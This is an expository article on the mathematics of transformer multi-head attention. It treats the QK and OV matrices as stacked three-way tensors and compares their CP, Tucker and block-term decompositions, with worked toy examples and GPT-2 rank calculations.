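# Multi-head attention as a low-rank tensor decomposition, and what this tells us about transformer weights

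## Attention heads, matrix rank and tensor decompositions

Transformers are the neural networks behind nearly all current language models, and multi-head attention is the part that moves information between positions in a text. An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, each with four weight matrices learned in training, named query, key, value and output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out how a trained model computes its answers, can't naively interpret the entries of these matrices, because many different settings of the four matrices produce exactly the same layer. The layer's computation depends on the matrices only through two products in each head. Together, the products from all the heads form three-way arrays of numbers, which are a kind of tensor. Mathematicians have been splitting tensors into simpler pieces since 1927, and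 the trained matrices give one of many possible splittings. Determining which pieces, if any, the model computes with is a separate and harder problem.

### One attention layer, step by step

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token by a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the model width. The vectors of $N$ tokens form the rows of an $N \times d$ matrix $X$. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has a width of 768 and, in each layer, $H = 12$ heads with a head dimension of $r = 64$ (Taylor, 2024, *Graphical tensor notation for interpretability*).

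Serret, Cortinovis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods*, write out the computation with tokens as rows. A head starts with three multiplications,

$$Q = XW_Q, \qquad K = XW_K, \qquad V = XW_V,$$

where each weight matrix is $d \times r$. Every token now has a query, a key and a value, each a vector of $r$ numbers. Next the head computes a score for every pair of tokens, $S = QK^\top/\sqrt{r}$. Entry $(i,j)$ is the dot product of token $i$'s query with token $j$'s key, and the division by $\sqrt{r}$ stops the scores from spreading out as $r$ grows. In a model that predicts the next token, a causal mask then removes every score with $j > i$, so that no token draws on text that comes after it.

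Softmax turns each row of scores into weights by exponentiating the scores and dividing each exponential by the sum of the exponentials in that row. For example, scores of 0 and 1.1 become roughly 1 and 3, so the weights are roughly 1/4 and 3/4. The resulting $N \times N$ matrix $A$ is the attention pattern, and its entry $A_{ij}$ is how much token $i$ "attends" to token $j$. The head then uses these weights to average the value vectors. The result, $Y = AV$, has $r$ numbers per token.

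The usual description of the last step lays the results of all heads side by side and multiplies them by one large output matrix with $Hr$ rows and $d$ columns. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, rewrite it. Cut the large matrix into $H$ blocks of $r$ rows, and call block $h$ the output matrix $W_O^h$ of head $h$. Matrix multiplication only ever pairs the columns of $Y_h$ with the rows of $W_O^h$, so

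$$(Y_1 \,|\, \cdots \,|\, Y_H)\begin{pmatrix} W_O^1 \\ \vdots \\ W_O^H \end{pmatrix} = Y_1W_O^1 + \cdots + Y_HW_O^H.$$

Suppose a layer has two heads of dimension 1, whose results for a token are 2 and 3, and an output matrix with rows $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Concatenating the results and multiplying by the matrix gives $(5,3)$, as does adding $2\cdot(1,0)$ and $3\cdot(1,1)$. Programmers prefer the first method because hardware runs one large multiplication faster than several small ones. The second makes the layer easier to understand because it shows that each head adds its own contribution and doesn't use the output of any other head in the same layer.

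### The QK and OV matrices

Now substitute the definitions of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ into all this. The layer's output becomes

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{X\,W_{QK}^h\,X^\top}{\sqrt{r}}\right) X\,W_{OV}^h, \qquad W_{QK} = W_QW_K^\top, \quad W_{OV} = W_VW_O.$$

The four matrices now appear only in two $d \times d$ products. The QK matrix scores pairs of tokens, and the OV matrix determines what an attended token contributes. Doubling every entry of $W_Q$ and halving every entry of $W_K$ changes all the queries and keys but leaves the layer's output the same, so a single coordinate of a query vector has no meaning by itself.

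This reading of attention comes from Elhage and colleagues, who write tokens as columns, so their matrix products are transposed relative to the ones above. They expect that others had already noticed most of the mathematics, and see their contribution as using it to analyze models. They also warn against running a model with the multiplied-out matrices, which are larger than their factors. In one head of GPT-2, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ together have 98,304 numbers, while the QK matrix has 589,824.

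The formula leaves out some details of real models. Biases can be folded into the weights, and so can layer normalisation, except for its rescaling of each token vector. Rotary position embedding (RoPE) is harder to fold in because it rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on token position. This inserts a rotation between $W_Q$ and $W_K^\top$, so the head has a different QK matrix for each distance between two tokens.

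A head's QK and OV matrices have separate functions. Elhage and colleagues show this with a thought experiment on attention-only transformers, in which they run the model once, record every attention pattern, then run it again with those patterns fixed. In the second run, the output is a linear function of the input tokens. All the nonlinearity is in the patterns, which each layer computes from its QK matrices and its input.

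Elhage and colleagues also found that this separation affects a model's predictions. In a model with a single attention layer, a head can only learn associations between three tokens: an earlier token, the present token that attends to it, and the next token, whose probability goes up. They call these associations skip-trigrams. The QK matrix links the first two tokens and the OV matrix links the first and third, but neither links all three. So if one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". They often found such mistakes in the weights of their small models.

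For such a model, one can multiply both matrices by the embeddings and read the results as tables over pairs of tokens. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. Every entry can be inspected, but there are too many for a person to take in.

### Rank and the singular value decomposition

The tables are much simpler than their size suggests, because their rank is low. The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent rows it has, or equivalently the smallest number of outer products that add up to it. The outer product of two vectors $u$ and $v$ is the matrix with entries $u_iv_j$. A QK matrix is a sum of $r$ outer products, one for each column of $W_Q$ paired with the corresponding column of $W_K$, so its rank is at most $r$. In GPT-2, the rank is at most 64, while a matrix of the same size could have rank up to 768.

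Each of these products is easy to read. It has a query direction $u$ and a key direction $v$, and it adds to the score of tokens $i$ and $j$ the amount of $u$ in token $i$ times the amount of $v$ in token $j$. Unfortunately the list of products isn't fixed by the matrix. The singular value decomposition (SVD) picks out a particular list by demanding more:

$$M = \sigma_1u_1v_1^\top + \sigma_2u_2v_2^\top + \cdots,$$

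where the $u$'s have length one and are perpendicular to each other, so are the $v$'s, and the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \cdots$ are not negative. The number of nonzero singular values is the rank. Here is a small case:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values are $2\sqrt2$ and $\sqrt2$. Dropping the second term leaves a rank-one matrix whose squared entries sum to 8, compared with 10 for the original, and no other rank-one matrix is closer to the original. More generally, by the Eckart–Young theorem, which Taylor also covers, the first $k$ terms of the SVD give the best approximation of rank $k$. A computer can find these terms quickly, and they are unique when all the singular values differ.

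It is worth keeping in mind where the perpendicular directions came from. The person doing the decomposition asked for them. Training didn't.

### Three-way tensors and their unfoldings

A three-way tensor is an array with three indices instead of two. Each index is a mode, and fixing one index leaves a matrix, a slice of the tensor. In their standard survey, Kolda and Bader (2009), in *Tensor Decompositions and Applications*, use a $3 \times 4 \times 2$ example that just counts to 24. Its two slices are

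$$X_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1&4&7&10\\2&5&8&11\\3&6&9&12 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 13&16&19&22\\14&17&20&23\\15&18&21&24 \end{pmatrix}.$$

An unfolding rearranges the tensor into a matrix with one mode as its rows. For the first mode, placing the two slices next to each other gives a $3 \times 8$ matrix. The second mode gives a $4 \times 6$ matrix and the third a $2 \times 12$ matrix. All three have rank 2 in this example, because each row is the row above it plus a constant. In general the three ranks can differ, unlike the row rank and column rank of a matrix, which are always equal.

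There are several ways to carry the idea of the SVD over to tensors. They stop being equivalent once there is a third mode.

### CP decomposition

The most direct generalisation replaces outer products of two vectors with outer products of three:

$$\mathcal{X} = \sum_{t=1}^{R} a_t \circ b_t \circ c_t, \qquad x_{ijk} = \sum_{t=1}^{R} a_{it}\,b_{jt}\,c_{kt}.$$

This is the CP (canonical polyadic) decomposition. Each summand is a rank-one term, and the smallest $R$ that works is the CP rank. The counting tensor has entries $x_{ijk} = i + 3(j-1) + 12(k-1)$. Each of the three summands in this formula depends on only one index, so each is a rank-one term. The first, for example, is $(1,2,3)\circ(1,1,1,1)\circ(1,1)$. Three terms are therefore enough, but two are not, so the CP rank is 3 even though every unfolding has rank 2.

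Two terms can get as close as anyone likes, though. Take a small number $\varepsilon$ and compute

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big[(1+\varepsilon i)\,(1+3\varepsilon(j-1))\,(1+12\varepsilon(k-1)) - 1\Big],$$

which is a difference of two rank-one terms. For the last entry, which should be 24, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ gives about 24.17 and $\varepsilon = 0.000001$ gives about 24.0002. Meanwhile the entries of the two terms grow to around a thousand and then around a million, and nearly cancel. So there is no best approximation with two terms, only an endless supply of better ones whose individual terms get more and more absurd. Anyone who hopes to read meaning off the terms should find this alarming.

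Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, that tensors without a best approximation can fill a region of positive volume, so a randomly chosen tensor can have a positive probability of being one. Finding the CP rank is also NP-hard, and no efficient general method is known. In practice, people choose $R$ by hand and fit the terms by iterative optimisation.

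### Tucker decomposition

The Tucker decomposition gives up on having separate terms. It looks for a small set of basis vectors in each mode, and a small core tensor $\mathcal{G}$ that records how they combine:

$$x_{ijk} = \sum_{p,q,s} g_{pqs}\,a_{ip}\,b_{jq}\,c_{ks}.$$

The Tucker ranks are the smallest basis sizes that can represent the tensor exactly. They equal the ranks of its three unfoldings, so they are easy to compute, unlike the CP rank.

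The counting tensor has Tucker ranks $(2,2,2)$. One choice of bases is $(1,1,1)$ and $(1,2,3)$ for the first mode, $(1,1,1,1)$ and $(0,3,6,9)$ for the second, and $(1,1)$ and $(0,12)$ for the third. The core is then a $2\times2\times2$ array whose only nonzero entries are $g_{211} = g_{121} = g_{112} = 1$. This simple form depends on the bases. Replacing $(1,2,3)$ with $(2,3,4)$, which spans the same plane together with $(1,1,1)$, adds an entry of $-1$ to the core. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that the numbers in a Tucker core have no direct interpretation. The replacement leaves the planes unchanged, though, so a Tucker decomposition does reliably give the set of directions that the tensor uses in each mode.

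### Block-term decomposition

De Lathauwer (2008), in *Decompositions of a Higher-Order Tensor in Block Terms*, introduced a family that sits between the other two. A block-term decomposition writes a tensor as a sum of several Tucker decompositions, each with its own small core. With one block it is a Tucker decomposition, and with all the blocks shrunk to rank one it is a CP decomposition. The member of the family that matters for attention has a low-rank matrix in two modes and a single vector in the third. Tensorlab's *Decomposition in multilinear rank-(L_r,L_r,1) terms*, a page on tensor software, gives it as

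$$\mathcal{X} = \sum_{t=1}^{R} (A_tB_t^\top)\circ c_t.$$

An attention layer arrives in this form, with one block per head.

A $2\times2\times2$ tensor from Kolda and Bader shows how blocks relate to rank-one terms. Its slices are

$$X_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0\\0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1\\-1&0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

As a block-term decomposition it is $X_1\circ(1,0) + X_2\circ(0,1)$, two blocks with one for each slice. (The blocks have rank 2, which is full rank for matrices this small. In a real attention head the rank is a small fraction of the width.) Each block splits further into two rank-one terms, so the tensor has a CP decomposition with four terms. But three will do:

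$$(1,0)\circ(1,0)\circ(1,-1) \;+\; (0,1)\circ(0,1)\circ(1,1) \;+\; (1,-1)\circ(1,1)\circ(0,1).$$

The first two terms act in both slices at once, and that is where the saving comes from. Someone who only ever took the slices apart one at a time, with an SVD of each, would find two terms in each slice and never see it. (With complex numbers even two terms suffice, an oddity with no counterpart for matrices, whose rank is the same either way.)

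### What to ask of a decomposition

All of these decompositions reproduce the tensor exactly if they have enough terms, so a person who wants to understand the weights needs a reason other than exactness to choose one.

Researchers want a decomposition with few parts. Elhage and colleagues hoped that "the right kind of matrix decomposition" would summarise their tables of 2.5 billion entries. Similarly, *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space that queries and keys share into low-rank components that a person can name.

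Simplicity can also be built into the training objective. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series on interpretability, describes a penalty of the form $[\,\|W_{QK}\|_*\,\|W_{OV}\|_*\,]^\beta$ with $\beta$ between 1/2 and 1, where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values. Suppose a head implements $n$ independent skip-trigrams of unit strength. Both sums are then $n$, so the penalty is $n^{2\beta}$. Using $n$ separate rank-one heads instead gives a penalty of 1 each and $n$ in total, which is less because $2\beta > 1$. Splitting one rank-one head into two half-strength copies multiplies the penalty by $2^{1-\beta}$, which is more than 1 because $\beta < 1$. The penalty therefore favours a separate head for each association, with no duplicates.

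They also want parts that the layer's function determines. If the same layer can be split into two different lists of parts, both exact and equally short, then at least some of those parts are a matter of convention. The doubled queries and the extra $-1$ in the Tucker core are both examples. Of the five formats that Tarasov and colleagues compare, CP is the only one they credit with a uniqueness guarantee (under a mild condition on the factors), and they call it the natural choice when the factors are supposed to carry meaning.

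The parts should also matter causally, meaning that if someone removes or alters a part in the running model, the output should change in the way the interpretation predicts. A decomposition can have few parts, all of them determined, and still fail this test. Take the $2\times2$ matrix from the SVD example as a toy QK matrix, and suppose that all the tokens a head can attend to have vectors along $(1,-1)$. The larger piece of the SVD then contributes zero to every score. The best rank-one approximation keeps that piece and drops the smaller one, which produces all of the head's scores. The SVD can't reveal this problem, because it is computed from the weights alone and the problem depends on the inputs.

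Removing a part can also mislead in the other direction. Elhage and colleagues point out that heads are partly interchangeable, so a head may have a weight of zero for some job because another head already does it.

Little work uses tensor methods this way. Tarasov and colleagues sort tensor methods for language models into seven stages, from tokenisation to interpretability. Tokenisation has no published work, and they judge interpretability the least developed of the other six. Apart from Taylor's diagrams, which they count as notation, they discuss three substantive interpretability projects. One drops the nonlinearity from a transformer's feed-forward layers so that each layer becomes exactly a three-way tensor. Another adds quadratic and cubic terms to sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding features in a model's activations. The third rewrites a whole transformer as a single four-way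 tensor that changes with the input. None of the three splits the attention weights of an ordinary trained model into parts that several heads share. Most of the survey is about making models smaller or reducing the computation they need. For those purposes, a factor is useful if it saves memory without much loss of quality, even if nobody knows what it represents.

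## Rewriting the four projections as tensor factors

To turn an attention layer into a tensor, compute the QK matrix of every head and stack the results. With $H$ heads and model width $d$ this gives an $H \times d \times d$ array, the QK tensor, with entries

$$t_{hij} = (W_{QK}^h)_{ij} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{r} (W_Q^h)_{i\ell}\,(W_K^h)_{j\ell}.$$

The tensor has a head mode indexed by $h$, a query mode indexed by $i$ (the coordinates of the token that attends) and a key mode indexed by $j$ (the coordinates of the token it attends to). Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2020), in *Multi-Head Attention*, stacked the QK matrices this way to find out what heads have in common. Klein, Kusch and colleagues (2026), in *Tucker Attention*, did the same for the OV matrices and worked out which Tucker ranks a standard layer can have.

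Stacking adds no new information, but it is useful because $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the factors in one decomposition of the stack, and one can then look for other decompositions.

A layer with $d = 4$, two heads and $r = 2$ is small enough to follow by hand. Let $e_i$ be the vector of length 4 with a one in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, and choose the weights

$$W_Q^1 = (e_1\,|\,e_2), \quad W_K^1 = (e_2\,|\,e_3), \qquad W_Q^2 = (e_1\,|\,e_4), \quad W_K^2 = (e_2\,|\,e_1).$$

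The QK matrices are then $e_1e_2^\top + e_2e_3^\top$ and $e_1e_2^\top + e_4e_1^\top$, or written out,

$$W_{QK}^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{QK}^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

When a token $x$ attends to a token $y$, the score before division by $\sqrt r$ is $x_1y_2 + x_2y_3$ in head 1 and $x_1y_2 + x_4y_1$ in head 2, so both scores contain the product $x_1y_2$.

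### One tensor in three formats

**One block per head.** Let $u_h$ be the vector of length $H$ with a one in position $h$ and zeros elsewhere. The stack is

$$\mathcal{T}_{QK} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} u_h \circ \big(W_Q^h W_K^{h\top}\big),$$

which is a block-term decomposition with $H$ blocks of rank at most $r$. Domanov and De Lathauwer (2018), in *On uniqueness and computation of the decomposition of a tensor*, study such decompositions and point out that when there are no more blocks than slices, finding the blocks amounts to finding a basis of low-rank matrices for the space that the slices span. For GPT-2, that space contains every weighted sum of the 12 QK matrices in a layer. A typical sum of two heads has rank 128, whereas each head has rank 64 at most. The trained heads are therefore unusual members of the space, which gives some idea of why the blocks can be unique under suitable conditions.

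**One term per internal dimension.** Each block is itself a sum of $r$ outer products. Write $q_{h\ell}$ and $k_{h\ell}$ for column $\ell$ of $W_Q^h$ and $W_K^h$. Then

$$\mathcal{T}_{QK} = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{\ell=1}^{r} u_h \circ q_{h\ell} \circ k_{h\ell}.$$

This is a CP decomposition with $Hr$ terms, or 768 for GPT-2. Each term consists of a head loading, a query direction and a key direction. All the head loadings are zeros and a single one, so every term acts in exactly one head, at strength one. In the toy layer the four terms are

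$$(1,0)\circ e_1\circ e_2 \;+\; (1,0)\circ e_2\circ e_3 \;+\; (0,1)\circ e_1\circ e_2 \;+\; (0,1)\circ e_4\circ e_1.$$

With the head loadings as columns, they form an $H \times Hr$ matrix, here

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Training adjusts the query and key directions and never touches $M$. Whoever chose the number of heads and the head dimension also chose $M$.

**A sparse core between two large bases.** Lay the query matrices of all the heads side by side to form $W_Q = (W_Q^1\,|\cdots|\,W_Q^H)$, with $d$ rows and $Hr$ columns, and do the same for $W_K$. (Most software stores the weights like this already.) The same tensor is then

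$$t_{hij} = \sum_{n,m=1}^{Hr} c_{hnm}\,(W_Q)_{in}\,(W_K)_{jm}, \qquad c_{hnm} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } n = m \text{ and column } n \text{ belongs to head } h,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This holds because, for a fixed head $h$, the core removes every product that pairs different columns or uses a column from another head, leaving the $r$ products in the definition of $t_{hij}$. In the toy layer, the two slices of the core are diagonal matrices whose diagonals, $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$, are the rows of $M$.

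Klein and colleagues prove this identity, which makes $W_Q$ and $W_K$ the query and key bases of a Tucker decomposition. A Tucker decomposition usually saves memory by having a small core, but in GPT-2 this core has $12 \times 768 \times 768$ entries, as many as the tensor being decomposed. The core doesn't need to be stored, however, because 768 of its entries are ones in known positions and the rest are zero.

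The identity also bounds the Tucker ranks. If $W_Q$ has rank $r_Q$, it factors as $V_QC_Q$, where $V_Q$ has $r_Q$ columns, and one can multiply $C_Q$ into the core and keep $V_Q$ as the query basis. After the same step for $W_K$, the core has size $H \times \mathrm{rank}(W_Q) \times \mathrm{rank}(W_K)$, so the Tucker ranks can't exceed those three numbers. The query and key ranks equal $\mathrm{rank}(W_Q)$ and $\mathrm{rank}(W_K)$ whenever each head's $W_Q^h$ and $W_K^h$ both have linearly independent columns. The head rank equals $H$ when no head's QK matrix is a weighted sum of the others.

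### Merging the terms that two heads have in common

Two rank-one terms that agree in two of their three vectors add up to a single rank-one term. In the toy layer,

$$(1,0)\circ e_1\circ e_2 + (0,1)\circ e_1\circ e_2 = (1,1)\circ e_1\circ e_2,$$

so the whole tensor is

$$\mathcal{T}_{QK} = (1,1)\circ e_1\circ e_2 \;+\; (1,0)\circ e_2\circ e_3 \;+\; (0,1)\circ e_4\circ e_1.$$

There are now three terms instead of four, and one of them has head loading $(1,1)$, meaning that it acts equally in both heads. Two terms wouldn't be enough. With $R$ terms, every unfolding of a tensor is a sum of $R$ rank-one matrices, so the CP rank is at least as large as the largest Tucker rank (*Tight Lower Bound on the Tensor Rank* (2019) covers this bound). The query unfolding of the toy tensor is

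$$\left(\begin{array}{cccc|cccc} 0&1&0&0&0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0&0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0&0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0&1&0&0&0 \end{array}\right),$$

with three independent rows. The key unfolding also has rank 3, and the head unfolding has rank 2 because neither slice is a multiple of the other. The Tucker ranks are therefore $(2,3,3)$ and the CP rank is 3.

It was easy to see the common term here, since $e_1$ is literally a column of both query matrices. Trained weights are less obliging. Rotate the internal coordinates of head 2 by 45 degrees, which gives

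$$W_Q^2 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(e_1+e_4\,|\,e_1-e_4), \qquad W_K^2 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(e_2+e_1\,|\,e_2-e_1).$$

Multiplying these out gives the same QK matrix as before, so the three-term decomposition still holds. But now no column of head 2 matches a column of head 1, so someone comparing the weight matrices column by column would conclude that the heads have nothing in common.

Cordonnier and colleagues therefore compare the QK matrices instead. They also suggest that two heads with identical scores, where $W_Q^2 = W_Q^1R$ for some rotation $R$, could have query matrices whose columns span perpendicular spaces. That can't be right, because multiplying by $R$ on the right only recombines the columns of $W_Q^1$, so the new columns span the same space as the old ones. Comparing the products is still sound advice, because the individual columns can look completely unrelated.

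### Collaborative heads

In a standard layer the head loadings are always zeros and a one, and a term with loading $(1,1)$ has no place to go except as two copies. Cordonnier and colleagues propose to let the loadings take any value. All heads then use the same two $d \times R$ matrices, $\widetilde W_Q$ and $\widetilde W_K$, and head $h$ has its own list $m_h$ of $R$ numbers that reweights their columns:

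$$\text{scores of head } h \;\propto\; X\,\widetilde W_Q\,\mathrm{diag}(m_h)\,\widetilde W_K^\top X^\top = \sum_{t=1}^{R} m_{ht}\,(X b_t)(X c_t)^\top,$$

where $b_t$ and $c_t$ are the columns of $\widetilde W_Q$ and $\widetilde W_K$. They call this collaborative attention. The right-hand side is slice $h$ of a CP decomposition with $R$ terms, multiplied by the tokens on both sides. Standard attention is the case where $R = Hr$ and $M$ has the blocks of ones shown above.

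They arrive at it from the Tucker decomposition. A dot product only ever multiplies coordinate $q$ of a query by coordinate $q$ of a key, so they require the core entry $g_{pqs}$ to be zero unless $q = s$. In the remaining sum,

$$t_{hij} = \sum_{q}\Big(\sum_p a_{hp}\,g_{pqq}\Big)\,b_{iq}\,c_{jq},$$

the part in brackets is one number for each head and each $q$. Call it $m_{hq}$, and the Tucker decomposition has become a CP decomposition.

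This gives a recipe for converting a layer that somebody has already trained. Multiply out the QK matrices, stack them, fit a CP decomposition with $R$ terms, and use its three factor matrices as $M$, $\widetilde W_Q$ and $\widetilde W_K$. If $R$ is at least $Hr$, an exact solution certainly exists, since the trained weights are one. For smaller $R$ it depends on the layer. The toy layer converts exactly with $R = 3$:

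$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&0\\1&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \widetilde W_Q = (e_1\,|\,e_2\,|\,e_4), \qquad \widetilde W_K = (e_2\,|\,e_3\,|\,e_1).$$

Free loadings allow more than merging. A loading can be negative, so a term can raise a score in one head and lower the corresponding score in another. A head is also no longer limited to rank $r$. Changing the second row of $M$ to $(1,1,1)$ gives head 2 a QK matrix of rank 3, which is impossible for a standard head with $r = 2$. Cordonnier and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a head can use as many dimensions as its attention pattern requires.

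The extra loadings are cheap to store. A collaborative layer needs $(2d+H)R$ numbers for its queries and keys, compared with $2dHr$ for a standard one. At GPT-2's size with $R = 768$, that is 1,188,864 instead of 1,179,648, an increase of less than 1%, and every term that one can do without saves 1,548 numbers. Running the layer is another matter. For each pair of tokens, a standard head computes a dot product of length 64, whereas a collaborative head computes one of length $R$. If someone converted GPT-2 with $R = 768$ and kept the original blocks of ones, 704 of the 768 products in each dot product would be multiplied by zero. (Serret and colleagues give a cost for the collaborative scores that grows only in proportion to the number of tokens. This looks like a slip, since each head still has an $N \times N$ table to fill in, and the count by Cordonnier and colleagues includes the $N^2$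 term.)

GPT-2's queries and keys also have biases, so the conversion has to put them somewhere. With row vectors $b_Q$ and $b_K$ for the biases of one head, the score of tokens $x_i$ and $x_j$ expands to

$$x_iW_{QK}x_j^\top \;+\; b_QW_K^\top x_j^\top \;+\; x_iW_Qb_K^\top \;+\; b_Qb_K^\top.$$

The last two parts don't depend on $j$. They shift all the scores in row $i$ by the same amount, and softmax cancels this shift. So the key bias has no effect, as Cordonnier and colleagues observe, and one can delete it from a trained model. The query bias adds one vector of $d$ numbers per head, $W_Kb_Q^\top$, which raises or lowers the score for attending to a given token by the same amount regardless of which token is attending. Cordonnier and colleagues store these vectors separately. One could instead append a constant 1 to every query token, which would make each vector an extra row of its head's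 slice.

### The sense in which attention is low-rank

In GPT-2, the QK tensor of each layer has $12 \times 768^2 = 7{,}077{,}888$ entries, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ together have $2 \times 768^2 = 1{,}179{,}648$ parameters, six times fewer. That sounds like a decent compression of the tensor. But a single QK matrix is also six times the size of its two factors. In general the ratio is

$$\frac{Hd^2}{2dHr} = \frac{d}{2r},$$

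and the number of heads cancels. The layer saves exactly as much as it would if its heads had no relation to each other.

The Tucker ranks lead to the same conclusion. Each head computes its queries from a space of at most 64 dimensions, but the spaces can differ between heads, and 12 of them are just enough to span all 768 dimensions. If the entries of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ were random, the Tucker ranks would with probability one be $(12, 768, 768)$, the highest possible for an array of this shape. The same argument gives $(H, d, d)$ for any layer with $Hr = d$. Klein and colleagues conclude that standard attention can express low-rank structure within a head but not across heads.

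For such a layer, when $W_Q$ has rank $Hr$ and the columns of each head's key matrix are linearly independent, the query unfolding has rank $Hr$, so the CP rank is at least $Hr$. The trained weights already give a decomposition with $Hr$ terms, so the CP rank is exactly $Hr$ and no exact decomposition has fewer terms. Terms could be merged in the toy layer because its two heads shared a query direction and a key direction, which left both $W_Q = (e_1|e_2|e_1|e_4)$ and $W_K = (e_2|e_3|e_2|e_1)$ with rank 3 instead of 4.

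A random array of this shape needs at least 4,579 rank-one terms, about six times as many as the 768 that attention has. Each term has $12 + 768 + 768$ numbers, but two of these only move scale from one vector to another, which leaves 1,546 degrees of freedom. With 4,578 terms there are 7,077,588 degrees of freedom, 300 fewer than the array has entries.

| | QK tensor of GPT-2's size, with random query and key weights | Random array of the same shape |
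|---|---|---|
| Rank of one head's slice | 64 | 768 |
| Tucker rank, head mode | 12 | 12 |
| Tucker rank, query mode | 768 | 768 |
| Tucker rank, key mode | 768 | 768 |
| CP rank | 768 | at least 4,579 |

Multi-head attention is thus a low-rank decomposition in the CP and block-term senses, but it has the highest possible rank in the Tucker sense. People who call attention weights "low-rank" usually mean that the slices are low-rank, which does not imply that the heads share anything.

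If $Hr$ is smaller than $d$, the query and key ranks are at most $Hr$, and some directions in a token's vector can't be read by any head in the layer. If $Hr$ is larger than $d$, the columns of $W_Q$ can't all be independent, so the lower bound on the CP rank is at most $d$. The argument above then no longer rules out a shorter decomposition.

Exact ranks are also very sensitive to small changes. If head 2's query direction in the toy layer changes from $e_1$ to $e_1 + 0.01e_3$, the rank of $W_Q$ becomes 4 and the CP rank rises from 3 to 4, although the old three terms still reproduce the tensor except for an error of 0.01 in one entry. Training never makes two directions agree exactly, so a trained layer will nearly always have full exact ranks. It is more sensible to ask how many terms, or how many basis vectors, give a close enough approximation. Klein and colleagues argue that if the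 tensors use all their dimensions, standard attention is already the most compact way to store them, and that a Tucker decomposition with a small core can be more compact only if they don't. Algebra can't settle whether they do, so it has to be measured in trained models.

### The OV tensor and the layer's output

The value and output matrices go through the same steps. Stacking the OV matrices gives the OV tensor, with entries $o_{hac} = (W_V^hW_O^h)_{ac}$ and a head mode, a value mode and an output mode:

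$$\mathcal{T}_{OV} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} u_h\circ\big(W_V^hW_O^h\big) = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{\ell=1}^{r} u_h\circ v_{h\ell}\circ w_{h\ell}.$$

Here $v_{h\ell}$ is a column of $W_V^h$ and $w_{h\ell}$ is a row of $W_O^h$. Each term measures how much of the direction $v_{h\ell}$ the attended token contains and writes that amount of $w_{h\ell}$ into the attending token. The Tucker form has the same core of zeros and ones as before. Its value basis is the concatenated $W_V$, and its output basis is the transpose of the full output matrix in the usual description of attention. Klein and colleagues stack the transposed OV matrices so that the third mode of both tensors corresponds to the attended token. The OV tensor has as many entries and parameters as the QK tensor, so together they have 14,155,776 entries and 2,359,296 parameters in each layer of GPT-2.

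With both tensors in hand, the layer needs four steps. Let $x_{ia}$ be coordinate $a$ of token $i$. The scores are

$$s_{hij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt r}\sum_{a,b} x_{ia}\,t_{hab}\,x_{jb},$$

and the causal mask and softmax turn them into the attention patterns $A_{hij}$ as before. Meanwhile the OV tensor determines what each token would contribute in each head,

$$z_{hjc} = \sum_a x_{ja}\,o_{hac},$$

and the output of the layer adds everything up:

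$$y_{ic} = \sum_{h}\sum_{j} A_{hij}\,z_{hjc}.$$

These formulas contain only the two tensors, so any other factorisation of them gives the same layer.

The two tensors share a head index, which is summed over last. Swapping heads 3 and 7 in both tensors therefore leaves the output unchanged, but swapping them in only one makes each head read from the positions that the other attends to. If a decomposition of the QK tensor has a term with loading $(1,1)$, the two heads share one component of their scores, but this implies nothing about what they do with the tokens they attend to. In the toy layer, head 1 could copy the attended token and head 2 could suppress it without any change to the QK tensor. Collaborative attention does not change the value and output matrices, so its heads share terms only on the QK side.

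Softmax also makes the terms of the two tensors behave differently. OV terms add: once the attention patterns are fixed, deleting one subtracts its own contribution from the output and leaves the other contributions unchanged. QK terms add up in the score, but exponentiating a sum multiplies. If one term adds 1.1 to a score and another adds 0.7, the first multiplies the exponential by about 3 and the second by about 2, so together they multiply it by 6. Dividing by the sum over the row then makes the effect of each term depend on every other token in the text. There is consequently no fixed amount of output that belongs to a QK term. (If the softmax weren't there, the two tensors would combine into one four-way tensor, and the difficulty would disappear.)

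In GPT-2, the token vectors include position information, so the formulas hold unchanged. With RoPE, the QK matrix at a distance of $\Delta$ tokens is $W_Q^hR_\Delta W_K^{h\top}$, where $R_\Delta$ consists of $r/2$ rotations, each acting on a pair of internal coordinates. The Tucker form keeps $W_Q$ and $W_K$ as its bases, and only the core changes. The core entries equal to 1 for head $h$ are replaced by $2\times2$ rotation blocks whose angles depend on $\Delta$.

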